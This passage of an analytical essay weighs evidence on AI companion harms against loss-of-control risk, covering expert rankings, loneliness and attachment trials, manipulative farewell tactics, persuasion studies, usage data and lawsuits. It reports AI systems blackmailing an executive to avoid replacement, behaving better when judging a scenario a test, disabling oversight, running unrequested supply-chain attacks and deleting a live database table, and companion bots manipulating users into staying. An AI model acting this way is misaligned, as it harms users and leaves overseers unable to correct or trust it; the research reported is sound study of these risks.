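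A low severity ranking, such as emotional dependence's 20th place, isn't a reason for chatbot companies to leave the problem to their users, either. Across nearly all the risks, the panel rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert argued that making affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

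### Where the categories put each danger

The overreliance category, which placed 20th, combines emotional dependence with misplaced trust, and the experts seem to have thought mainly about misplaced trust. Its place therefore shouldn't be read as the panel's ranking of companion harm. Saeri and colleagues print five comments on overreliance, chosen partly because they represent patterns across the panel. The examples include the loss of critical judgment in healthcare and government, and lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations, but none of the five comments mentions friendship, romance or therapy.

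Experts raised companion harms under other headings instead:

- An expert on the loss of human agency wrote that daily use of AI as a conversational partner or therapist had already been linked to suicide, and feared a spike among young people.
- An expert on competitive dynamics quoted a news report about Adam Raine's death and blamed competition for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. This person gave no probability at all to merely minor harm.
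- An expert who listed false information as a top concern gave "LLM psychosis" as an example of it.
- Under toxic content, an expert pointed to sexual chatbots and to evidence that Meta's AI had started erotic conversations with minors.
- Under disinformation, an expert described companies and foreign states using romantic avatars to make people fall in love, extract information from them and change their views.

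Two of these categories, competitive dynamics and false information, are in the top five. The comments are from individuals and can't show how much companion harm contributed to any score. But they show that some experts counted companion harm under other categories, and the 20th-place ranking doesn't include that harm.

Manipulation is scattered across even more rows. The definition of dangerous capabilities, the top risk, lists "persuasion and manipulation" among the abilities that could cause mass harm. Targeted manipulation of one person for gain falls under fraud and scams, and political manipulation falls under disinformation. The definition of overreliance mentions people who exploit a user's trust, and the definition of misalignment includes systems that manipulate people to gain power. If a companion app persuaded its users to vote for a candidate, an expert could reasonably have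 put it in any of several rows. The study can therefore be used to rank manipulation high or low, depending on which row is chosen.

Loss of control has no row of its own either. Misalignment is the closest, but its definition covers small failures as well as large ones. One expert's example was a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars. The dangerous capabilities category ranked first, but this doesn't mean that loss of control did, because the category includes people who misuse AI on purpose as well as systems that copy themselves beyond their operators' reach. One rater based a judgment of severe harm in this category on drone warfare in Ukraine, where soldiers are using the technology as intended. The passive form of loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, fits best under loss of human agency.

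Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may hide important distinctions. They kept the categories broad because the experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, plus the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. A study designed for the dispute over tiers would need far fewer items. Experts could give separate ratings for emotional dependence, suicide after chatbot use, manipulation by a company's own product, and a system that its operators can't shut down.

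### What an average severity means

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains how the researchers calculated average severity. They number the levels from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, multiply each number by the probability of that level, and add up the results:

average severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

In their example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Its average severity is

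0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

The average severity is calculated like expected harm, except that it uses the number of the level in place of the amount of harm. In the physical column, level 3 is 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 is anything up to a million, and level 5 runs from a million deaths to the extinction of humanity. One step up the scale can multiply the deaths by ten thousand but adds only one point to the score. If substantial harm means 50 deaths, severe harm 10,000 and catastrophic harm 1 million, the expected number of deaths in the example is 51,515. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for 97% of those deaths but only a tenth of the average severity.

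Averaging can even reverse the order of two risks. With the same death figures, compare a risk that is certain to cause severe harm with one that has an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm:

| | Certain severe harm | Even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average severity | 4 | 3 |
| Expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 1 million | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths if a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 10,000 | 4 billion |

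The first risk has the higher average severity, but the second would kill 50 times as many people in expectation, or 400,000 times as many if the catastrophe is extinction. But if the severe harm were 900,000 deaths and the catastrophe a million, the average would put the two risks in the right order.

The panel's own answers show a similar pattern. False information is in the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while misalignment, at about 17%, is not. Experts must have thought false information was more likely to cause harm in the middle of the scale, enough to outweigh its smaller chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes should rank by the chance of catastrophe, which would put misalignment above false information and level with competitive dynamics.

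Averaging favours a risk that is almost certain to do moderate harm over one that will probably do little harm but might do an enormous amount. Companion harm is more like the first kind of risk and loss of control more like the second, so averaging cannot explain why overreliance ranks so low. A scale based on deaths would probably widen the gap between misalignment and overreliance, while a column for emotional injury would probably narrow it. The published ranking lacks both, so a critic who corrects only one of these faults will produce a list that suits one side.

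*Severity × Likelihood* also plots each risk's average severity against its probability of substantial or worse harm, and marks the upper right as the area that needs immediate attention. The chart resembles a risk matrix, a grid that many organisations use to sort dangers into boxes by likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed that such grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. He also found that when frequent harms are mild and rare ones grave, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Companion harm and loss of control fit that description well. The MIT chart avoids some of these problems by giving each risk an exact position instead of a box. But its likelihood axis has a single cut-off, so a 50% chance of one death counts the same on that axis as a 50% chance of extinction.

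The columns are also hard to compare. A $100 billion loss and a million deaths are both level 5, which amounts to $100,000 per death. US regulators now value a statistical life at about $13 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others wrote that cybercrime and scams had already passed the catastrophic level, which they took to be $20 billion a year.

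Saeri and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In a pilot with six experts, they set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. They also concede that a permanent authoritarian regime, which is level 5, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

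Another expert asked whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI. Each expert had to choose. Knox and colleagues' test for companion harm requires the difference, and an expert who counted every suicide by a chatbot user would give a higher score.

### How far to trust the probabilities

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reach that level. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 90%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes. They say their figures summarize what experts believe and are not claims about how often the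 events would happen. They describe 10% as a convenient threshold for comparing risks.

The researchers also give reasons to think the figures are too high. The panelists specialize in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation took part, and others joined through a public form or professional networks. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field, which may especially concern them.

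These biases affect the numbers for both overreliance and misalignment, so they may distort the ranking of the two less than the numbers themselves. But they could be stronger for one risk than the other. People often start working on misalignment because they already believe it could be catastrophic, while a specialist in overreliance may have come to it from psychology or product design.

The average also hides disagreement among the experts. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the more disputed risks because there are no past cases to start from. One expert doubted that existing AI tools were advanced enough to form their own goals. Another expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that dangerous misalignment could go undetected.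 A third expected many narrow systems with many smaller failures. When experts are this divided, the mean may not match any expert's estimate. If half of a panel said 4% and the other half 30%, the mean would be 17%.

As a check, Saeri and colleagues note that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. The question they cite, from the website Metaculus, is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Their own threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher, so the agreement is weak support for their results.

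Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, put the chance that AI would kill more than about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These figures are far below the Delphi study's 17% for misalignment, and the tournament's higher threshold accounts for much of the difference. A 17% chance of a million deaths means 170,000 expected deaths. A 0.01% chance of 800 million means 80,000, and a 0.35% chance means 2.8 million. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe in the Delphi study need not involve deaths and the tournament's figures include deliberate misuse of AI.

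Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That was the median answer of its AI specialists, while the superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, gave 0.38%. This eightfold disagreement has little effect on the ranking by expected deaths. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.38% is a little under 0.05% per decade, several hundred times the break-even probability in the earlier example of 10,000 companion deaths. A person who accepted the superforecasters' figure could rank companion harm first only by attributing almost all of that risk to human misuse or by rejecting expected deaths as the measure.

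Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a specific case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind, or the groups may have differed. Either way, a survey of this kind can't reliably distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk.

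## Controlled experiments on users and on models

Experiments can directly measure some of what the surveyed experts could only estimate. In trials on people, researchers randomly assign participants to different chatbots and compare the groups. In experiments on models, researchers run the same situation many times and count how often a model does something it shouldn't.

### Relief from loneliness

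In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion bot, texting a human stranger, browsing YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness, on a 100-point scale, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the bot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference.

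The chatbot group had 54 people and the human group had 46, too few to show that the two are equally good. The researchers had also excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a question about the instructions, although the results held when they included those people.

In a larger, week-long experiment, one group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Over the seven days, a session lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. That drop is about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people in a sample differ), which is small by convention. After their sessions, the chatbot users were roughly 5 points less lonely than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

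That gap didn't widen over the week. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, perhaps because participants found the daily questions supportive. The chatbot therefore seems to have given similar relief each day, with no sign that the effect accumulated. Dropout may also have skewed the results, since 23% of the chatbot group quit, compared with 14% of the control group, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts.

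The relief depends on how the chatbot talks. In another of their experiments, 1,381 people used a caring companion, a formal general assistant, or a bot limited to tasks like arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the limited bot. People's ratings of how heard they felt averaged 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. A final experiment measured loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had influenced people's answers. The companion's users were still 11 points less lonely than the limited bot's.

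This is a real benefit for somebody alone late at night, but a chatbot isn't as good as human company over a longer period. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a preregistered study, one whose plan was fixed in advance, in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared daily texting with a random human peer and daily chats with a highly supportive chatbot. Texting the human peer reduced loneliness more over time. Li told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but "cannot replace humans to build connections".

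### Assigned use and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

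The revised version of this trial found no significant effect of any assigned condition, although people often cite the trial as proof that chatbots make users lonelier. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The second finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because nobody assigned those people to heavy use. A participant whose relationship ends in the second week might become lonelier and also spend more time talking to ChatGPT. In the data, she would look like someone harmed by heavy use. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not for everything that happens to them afterwards. Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

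The correlation does not rule out harm from chatbots either. Heavy use could well make some people lonelier, and loneliness could then lead them to use the chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing and attributes this to reduced contact with other people. This mechanism is plausible, but people who are already withdrawing from their friends would show the same pattern.

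The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Researchers can use its results to compare voice with text, or personal with non-personal conversation, but the results can't show whether a month of ChatGPT is better or worse than a month without it. Knox and colleagues' definition of companion harm requires that comparison, or one with a more responsibly designed product.

### Warmer chatbots and attachment

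A trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes close to making the second comparison. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend while changing as little else about it as they could.

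A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts those lists towards relationship-seeking behaviour: humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. Adding the vector made the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, by varying the vector's strength from −1 to +1. Written instructions could have had a similar effect, but users can persuade a model to ignore them, and their strength can't be set precisely.

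The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults and gave each person one version. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics, and 89% finished. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Points are on 100-point scales, and SD stands for standard deviation.

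| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---:|
| How engaging users found the chatbot | +7.4 points |
| How helpful users found it | No significant difference |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
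| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session, and their advantage in mood shrank too. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues use psychologists' terms to describe this, saying that people kept "wanting" the chatbot while "liking" it less, a pattern researchers also find in addiction.

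Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and found that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.28. Ordinary chatbots were thus already fairly close to the level at which trial participants grew most attached.

About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Epidemiologists call this the "number needed to harm", but here the harm is a pattern in questionnaire answers. A person who feels a little sadder each Friday when the chat ends may still see friends and go to work as before.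 The trial found growing attachment, which might come before emotional reliance, but did not find that people's lives got worse.

When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did so. Averaged across the versions, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to do this than people with cold ones. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on participants' own reports of attachment.

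The topic of conversation had a slight effect on wellbeing. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had a single conversation at the start of the month, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm, although they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

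These results fit better with the loneliness experiments than the headlines suggest. De Freitas and colleagues measured feelings minutes after a chat and found that people felt less lonely. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved after a chat, but wellbeing did not improve over the month. The caring manner that made a companion better at relieving loneliness resembles the warmth that made people more attached. A company that removed that manner to prevent dependence would probably also remove much of the relief.

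### Manipulation at the moment of leaving

Knox and colleagues suggested that companions that act anxious about abandonment could harm their users, but did not test this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies per app and classified each one by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one tactic that they counted as manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for wellness, produced no such replies.

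The definition is broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a friend might say at the end of a party. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of the farewells still drew another tactic, such as a claim that the companion would suffer, a hint that it had a secret to tell, or role-played physical restraint. The audit can't establish whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

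To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants were then free to leave.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
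| Claim that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Suggestion that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The hint worked by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. Participants' own ratings suggest that enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, including one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

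A second trial, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, tested only the hint, after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. It worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. In a third trial, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. They thought worse of the company when the reply was needy or coercive. The hint did not measurably damage its reputation, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have little reason to drop the hint, the most effective tactic.

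This is good evidence that a chatbot can manipulate people. The harm in the experiment was small, at most about 80 seconds of a paid participant's time. If the same trick worked every day for a year, it would take about eight hours from each user. It might instead wear off, drive the user away, or become part of a damaging habit. The experiments lasted one session and did not measure loneliness, dependence or sleep, so they don't rule out any of these possibilities.

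### Persuading people about politics and money

Unlike companion harms, the effects of political persuasion could reach people who never use a companion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model more persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models.

Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would turn a 6-point shift in opinion into one of about 9 points. Using a larger model made much less difference, as did tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most. The most persuasive models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the changes that made them more persuasive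 also made their claims less accurate.

That last result makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. A model that changes someone's mind by presenting ten relevant facts has persuaded her with evidence. If three of the supposed facts are false and she can't check them during the conversation, the model has exploited her trust. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the average shift in opinion alone.

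*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that models were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on an opinion scale because it costs the giver money.

Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. A model prompted to manipulate people could change both their beliefs and their behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health. But the results varied by subject and country, and how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. So although PolyBuzz used manipulative farewells about twice as often as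 Replika in the audit of companion apps, it was not necessarily twice as good at keeping people from leaving.

None of these experiments shows that AI has manipulated a population, or that it soon will. The participants agreed to a conversation and usually got paid for it, whereas most voters would never start one with a campaign's chatbot. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one voter in ten has such a conversation, and 40% of the effect survives until polling day, the average shift across the electorate is 0.4 points. Many people whose opinions moved would still vote as before, since someone whose support for a policy drops from 80 to 70 still supports it. If the opposing campaign uses a similar model, part of the shift cancels out.

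Donations are limited evidence too, because someone who gives a small sum to a persuasive stranger may still refuse to change her vote or ignore a safety warning. The canvassers also show that skilled persuasion is not new and that societies live with a good deal of it.

On the other hand, experiments that use short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot could underestimate how much a trusted companion might influence someone over a year. A single company could also change the behaviour of a model that hundreds of millions of people use, a reach no team of canvassers could match. Testing the long-term effects properly would mean trying to manipulate people for many months without their knowledge, which no ethics board should allow.

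### Models that exceed their instructions

Experiments on models can go further, because a simulated attack has no real victims. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches victims through software or suppliers they depend on. The targets were outside the model's assigned task, and nobody had asked for the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

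The institute ran the whole test in simulation, on a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous hacking activity. Switching off the filters makes sense for studying how the model itself behaves, but the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the finished product would do the same thing with them running.

To complete an attack, a model has to begin one and be good enough at hacking to finish it. Astra's higher figure could therefore mean that it goes beyond its task more often than the other model, or that it succeeds more often when it does. Either would make Astra more dangerous, but they call for different remedies. Training a model to respect its limits addresses the first, while the second is a reason to give even a fairly obedient model less access.

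Some earlier tests pushed models harder towards bad behaviour. In the test that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs" before it disabled an oversight mechanism. A critic could reasonably say that the model was following orders. That objection is weaker against the institute's result, because the attack was not part of the assignment.

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model acted as an assistant with email access at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure describes behavior in an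 extreme situation, not in ordinary office work.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If a model behaves better when the situation looks like a test, a good result in any laboratory test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in actual use. The 96% rate may instead overstate the risk, since a contrived scenario can produce behaviour that would hardly ever occur outside the laboratory, and the two errors need not cancel out.

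No one lost control of anything in these tests. The researchers could end each run at any time, and the blackmailed executive was fictional. The tests are mainly evidence about what Bengio and colleagues call propensity.

### Rare injuries and unprecedented catastrophes

Trials on people measure small changes in the average user well but can easily miss severe harm to a few. In the Oxford trial, the 95% interval for the effect of a warm chatbot on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If warm chatbots severely harmed one user in a hundred, lowering that person's emotional health by 3 standard deviations, and did not affect the other 99, the average would fall by 0.03. That is well within the interval, so the trial could still find "no discernible effect".

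Deaths are harder still to detect. If a trial follows 2,000 people for a month and none of them is seriously harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 670 (3 divided by the number of participants). Among 50 million users, that would be 75,000 people. The real figure is presumably far lower, but the trial is too small to show this. To lower the limit to one in a million, researchers would have to follow 3 million people and see no cases.

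A trial of volunteers may also leave out the people most at risk. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that people with psychosis, social anxiety or few friends face a greater risk than the general public. Someone who is becoming paranoid may tell a chatbot about a suspicion, grow more certain when it agrees, and then describe the suspicion more forcefully, which draws stronger agreement. Trying to provoke this in patients would be unethical, so the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot in 300 conversations. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The result makes the feedback loop more plausible on the chatbot's side, but it can't show how a real patient would respond.

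A loss of 0.05 standard deviations, the largest loss within the Oxford interval, would be barely noticeable to one person, but across 50 million users it would equal the total loss if 2.5 million people each lost a full standard deviation. The trials therefore do not rule out a large total harm from companions, though they make it unlikely that a few weeks of ordinary use badly damages most people. Anyone who ranks companion harm high because they expect such damage has reason to reconsider.

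Tests on models have almost the opposite strengths. Researchers can repeat a run thousands of times and let it end in disaster, so they can observe rare, severe behaviour. Even a modest rate per run matters when a model is widely used. At 6.3% per run, a model that met the same situation 50 times would have about a 96% chance of completing at least one attack, if the runs are independent.

Such tests leave out everything around the model. A catastrophe would require four steps: a system in use gets a suitable opportunity, it exceeds its instructions, the defences around it fail, and people can't recover control. The institute measured something close to the second step, and its figure was 29.2%. Suppose, very crudely, that each of the other three steps has a probability of 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 3,400, more than 200 times the break-even probability of 1.25 in a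 million from the earlier example of 10,000 companion deaths against extinction. If each of the three has a probability of 1%, the chance is about 1 in 3.4 million, and companion harm ranks first. The same test result is compatible with both rankings because no experiment has measured the other three steps.

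## Usage records and case reports from deployed systems

Chatbot companies hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so injuries too rare for a trial to detect can appear in their records. Lawsuits describe some of these injuries in detail. Evidence about loss of control also grew in 2026, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step supervision, broke into the servers of outside organisations.

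### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment while using ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports these estimates as shares of weekly users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares into numbers of people.

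| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The attachment row comes closest to measuring emotional reliance.

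Some of the people counted in the table were probably flagged by mistake. OpenAI explains that a system searching for rare conditions has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 600,000 people, and 40% of those flags would be false alarms. It would also miss 40,000 real cases.

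The figures also cover only a single week. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people each time, to more than 62 million, if they were always different people. The weekly share isn't enough to narrow that range.

ChatGPT did not necessarily cause any of this distress. Someone thinking about suicide at three in the morning may open ChatGPT because nobody they know is awake. They count towards the 0.15% whether the conversation makes them worse, helps them or has no effect. OpenAI's records cover only people who used ChatGPT, so they offer no comparison group. People can become attached to ChatGPT only by using it, but someone who had given up on friendship years earlier might show the same signs as someone who dropped their friends for the chatbot.

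The records are better evidence about ChatGPT's replies than about its users' health. OpenAI estimated that a GPT-5 update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health or suicide, and by about 80% in those where users showed emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in hard cases, but they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

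OpenAI wrote the standards and measured its own compliance with them, and a better reply doesn't always prevent an injury. Even so, the update somewhat supports the earlier argument that companies can make quick progress on companion harm and see the results.

OpenAI warned that its later estimates might not be comparable with these, because it was still refining its methods. For the same reason, multiplying the 2025 shares by a more recent user count would misrepresent growth.

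### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might affect people, whereas OpenAI counted people who seemed to be in trouble. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025 for three ways a chatbot could disempower its user: distorting the user's picture of reality, replacing their moral judgment, and taking over decisions that should reflect their own values.

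The ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or does afterwards. A woman who asks Claude to write a message to her boyfriend hands over a personal decision, but the message may say exactly what she means.

Severe potential for distorted reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This figure includes both conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion and those in which it supplied invented information, so it is not the rate of reinforced delusions. The other two kinds were less common, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

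The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled (0.048%), they found evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief. In about 270 (0.018%), they found evidence that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had taken real-world action based on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

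Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, since a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. The figures could also be too high. Another Claude model did the rating, and the researchers report that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so if the model rated a case severe and a human rated it moderate, they would still count as agreeing.

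About 8% of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of Claude's use. A companion app, where nearly every conversation is personal, might therefore have a much higher rate than Claude overall. Signs of actual disempowerment were more common among users who were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

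In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models that month, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them, because the mix of people who gave feedback may also have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would overlook many of them.

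Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted reality, assuming people use it much as they use Claude. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week has 20 chances to appear in Anthropic's count.

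### What the lawsuits establish

Many of the plaintiffs are parents of teenagers. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, cites a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots every day. Many presumably used them for homework, so the share who use a chatbot as a companion every day is probably lower.

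Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. She alleged that he had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. She also alleged that it caused him to withdraw from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he wrote about self-harm. Court documents that Duffy describes show that he was exchanging messages with the chatbot just before he died, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

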